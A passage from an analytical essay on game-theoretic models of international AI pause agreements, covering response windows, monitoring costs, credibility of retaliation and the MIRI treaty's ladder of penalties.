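This comes to 4.0 with no lag, 4.4 with a one-year lag and 5.2 with a four-year lag. Pacing is worth 5.0, so it fails once the lag exceeds about three years. With a smaller hazard, much less secrecy is enough to make pacing fail.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
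|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 38 months |
| 18% | 85 months |
| 20% or more | Any |

These lags depend on the example's fairly modest rates. If profits, hazards and discounting all moved four times as fast, each lag would be a quarter as long, so a lag of 13 months would become about three.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example through embedded evaluators. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If they cannot observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first.

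### How much time a country has to respond

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, replaces the two firms with two countries and assigns a cost to detection. The model uses the takeoff period from Gan's model of competing labs. One country is six months ahead of the other, and both agree to stop research on more capable AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. The main danger is that the follower secretly continues the banned research and overtakes the paused leader.

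Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower relies heavily on ideas that spread from the leader. Suppose the gap is 6 units and the follower covers 1 unit a month, 0.8 by copying and 0.2 through its own research. After the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy. When the gap has halved, copying adds only 0.4 units a month, so the follower's total speed has dropped to 0.6. It catches up about 12 months after the leader stops.

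Those 12 months are the leader's response window, the time it has to find and answer a secret advance before that advance becomes decisive. Gan uses the term "breakout" for an advance that nobody answers in time. The table shows the countries' payoffs in each case, with the leader's first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

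The payoffs come from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

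Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that it would expose a secret programme. If the response window is w months, a breach escapes notice with probability e^(−mw). A violator that escapes gets 3.2. If the other country finds the breach in time, it restarts its own programme, and both get 1.0. Each country keeps the agreement if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

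Subtracting 1.0 from both sides gives 1.5 ≥ 2.2 × e^(−mw), so the monitoring needed is

m ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

With a window of 12 months, that is 0.032 findings a month, or one about every 31 months. A shorter window requires more monitoring.

Each country also has to be willing to pay. Monitoring costs each of them 27 × m, and the agreement is worth 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 more to each than a race. The most they will pay for is

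m ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if 0.383 / w is at most 0.0556, so w must be at least 6.89 months. With a shorter window, adequate monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth.

The window shrinks even if both countries comply. Their AI systems don't advance, but they keep installing chips, and their total computing power doubles every six months. After 24 months they have 16 times as much. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of computing power, so a secret programme launched then would begin with four times the research capacity of one launched at the start.

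| Month of the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of the agreement after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, about halfway through the planned pause. The leader is still as far ahead as when the pause began, so the governments can learn little from the visible gap about how much time they have left.

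In this model, monitoring can deter a country from breaking out even when the attempt would probably succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence, an attempt would succeed 1.5 / 2.2 = 68 percent of the time. The country holds back only because the 32 percent chance of ending up in a race cancels the expected gain. A government that misjudged the odds, or valued control more highly, might try anyway. To cut the success rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend 5.2 on monitoring to protect a gain of 1.5. Even if each spent the whole 1.5, a breakout would succeed 51 percent of the time.

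### What lengthens or shortens the agreement

The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how quickly a country can restart.

| Change from the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes one month after a finding | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
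| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower relies less on copying (41% of its initial progress instead of 81%) | 2.5 |
| Follower has the leader's computing power but is still six months behind | It cannot start |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | It cannot start |

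Halving the cost of monitoring covers almost the whole pause. After month 31.8, a follower would need more time to catch up than the pause has left, so the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed. Matching safety research helps by making the pause itself safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it and are willing to pay more for monitoring.

More equal rivals have less time because progress from a follower's own research, unlike progress from copying, does not slow as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, which is shorter than the catch-up time, so even these two countries could begin an agreement.

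If the leading AI companies are only a few months apart and have similar numbers of chips, they resemble the equal rivals more than the main example. An accord among them could then start only if monitoring were cheap.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

A country that answers a breach by racing also raises its own risk of catastrophe. In Gan's example it restarts development anyway, because its payoff is 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits. Restarting wins back half of the strategic control, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe. Subtracting 0.6 for the extra development and 0.2 for the lower expected value of survival leaves a net gain of 0.4.

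With the other numbers unchanged, that gain disappears if a race between the two countries carries more than a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, and a country would then rather wait. A potential violator that knew this could break the agreement without fearing a response, and no amount of monitoring would deter it.

The scenario behind the model has much higher risks than the payoff table. A race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so at first the leader would not be willing to restart it. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the leader's threat to restart believable, but the agreement can hold only until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the leader would be willing to restart from the first day. But the agreement is worth so little to either country that it lasts only until month 0.1,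 or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result for very high risks, where firms pace themselves without any threat of punishment. The results differ because in their model the risk depends only on the most capable firm. A firm that chases a violator from behind adds no danger, and the violator faces the full hazard even if nobody follows it. In Gan's model, a second country in the race doubles the risk from 20 to 40 percent, so advancing alone can be attractive even when retaliation would be reckless. Gan's assumption seems more realistic for AI developers, since each company that trains a dangerous model can have its own accident.

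As in the prisoner's dilemma, the prospect of forgiveness weakens the threat. A violator that expects to return to the pause on the old terms gets 3.2 if its breakout succeeds and 2.5 if it fails, so it does better by breaching either way. Gan avoids this problem by assuming that a country cannot stop an advance once it has begun. A real agreement would need a smaller penalty that continued after cooperation resumed, such as closer inspections or the surrender of some chips.

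### What the two models leave out

Both models have only two players. With more players, a country or company outside the agreement could catch up while the members paused. The members would also have to agree on whom to punish, since a general return to racing would harm those who had kept their promises.

Gan states that there is no evidence for choosing the values given to survival and control, and that the dates depend on the chosen inputs and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Small changes in the inputs can shift the dates. If the leader would win 60 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from the agreement, which then holds only until month 2.9.

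Gan's game also ends with a breakout, so the injured country cannot impose sanctions afterwards or refuse to cooperate on other matters. Such penalties would make a breach less tempting, so the model may understate how long an agreement can last, unless the violator's lead protects it from punishment. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, but in Gan's simulation, a leader that restarted on schedule would still finish first, at month 39.6.

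Other assumptions make agreement look easier than it would be. One is that every finding is true, so the countries never start a race over a false alarm. Another, used in Gan's main estimates of the safety gain, is that the danger from both programmes ends when the first country finishes. On that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent. If the danger instead lasts until the follower also finishes, the same pause cuts the chance only from 99 to 79 percent.

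In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so they cannot raise the threshold by spending more on safety research. The model also has no false alarms.

### A ladder of penalties inside the window

Neither model has any penalty between doing nothing and racing. The MIRI team's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has several, starting with diplomacy and economic pressure and allowing force as a last resort. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the treaty.

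| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The accused country acknowledges a complaint | 36 hours |
| It explains itself | 5 days |
| The council considers the case and may call for an inspection | None |
| The accused country opens the site | 24 hours after the call |
| The council requires more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, or calls for sanctions | None |
| Members restrict trade, assets or visas, or appeal to the UN Security Council | None |
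| Members sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware | Last resort, but sooner in an emergency |

The steps with a time limit add up to six days, which is short by the standards of other treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure, allows up to ten days for an explanation, and WTO consultations can take 60 days.

Whether that is fast enough depends on how much of the response window is left. At the start of Gan's pause, the window is about five months longer than the critical 6.89 months. That margin shrinks to 52 days at month 12 and six days at month 18. At month 18, the complaint and the wait for site access would use up all six days before the council had deliberated or the inspectors had looked at anything.

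Economic sanctions would take even longer to work, because a country in the middle of a secret AI project would already have its chips. Even long-lasting sanctions can fail. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The council could also deadlock, because it can order an inspection only by consensus. The United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites, much as a WTO member can keep the appeals court empty. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country rely on its own intelligence services. A member with credible evidence may take protective action, including military action, without the council's approval, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The other members promise not to retaliate against a measured response, which could stop the retaliation after one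 round, as WTO authorization does. But the country that acts would be judging its own case, and a mistake could start a war.

Like other graduated sanctions, the ladder therefore suits minor breaches. To respond to a large secret project, members would have to skip most of the steps. The emergency exception allows this, but the remaining options are drastic.

A fast penalty that members could reverse would fill the gap. Scher and colleagues suggest hardware that would let the council switch off chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. The council could then stop a violator without starting a second dangerous programme, so this threat would be easier to believe than a threat to resume racing. The switch would not work on chips that a country had hidden before anyone fitted it. They expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop.

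The proposal would also let the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, to prevent a rapid breakout. In Gan's model the window shrinks because computing power keeps growing, so a production limit would directly slow the shrinking. Scher and colleagues considered going further and dismantling existing chips along with the industry that makes them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed, leaving plenty of time for sanctions. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI systems.

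A fixed limit on training also becomes looser every month, because better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to revise such limits at yearly meetings or as often as every couple of months. A year is longer than the critical window in Gan's example, so a country could use newly discovered methods to complete a breakout before the next meeting. Scholefield and colleagues would instead give an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development when they find the risk unacceptable. The network could order a pause before anyone has gained a lead, so the pause would not depend on a rival's willingness to race.
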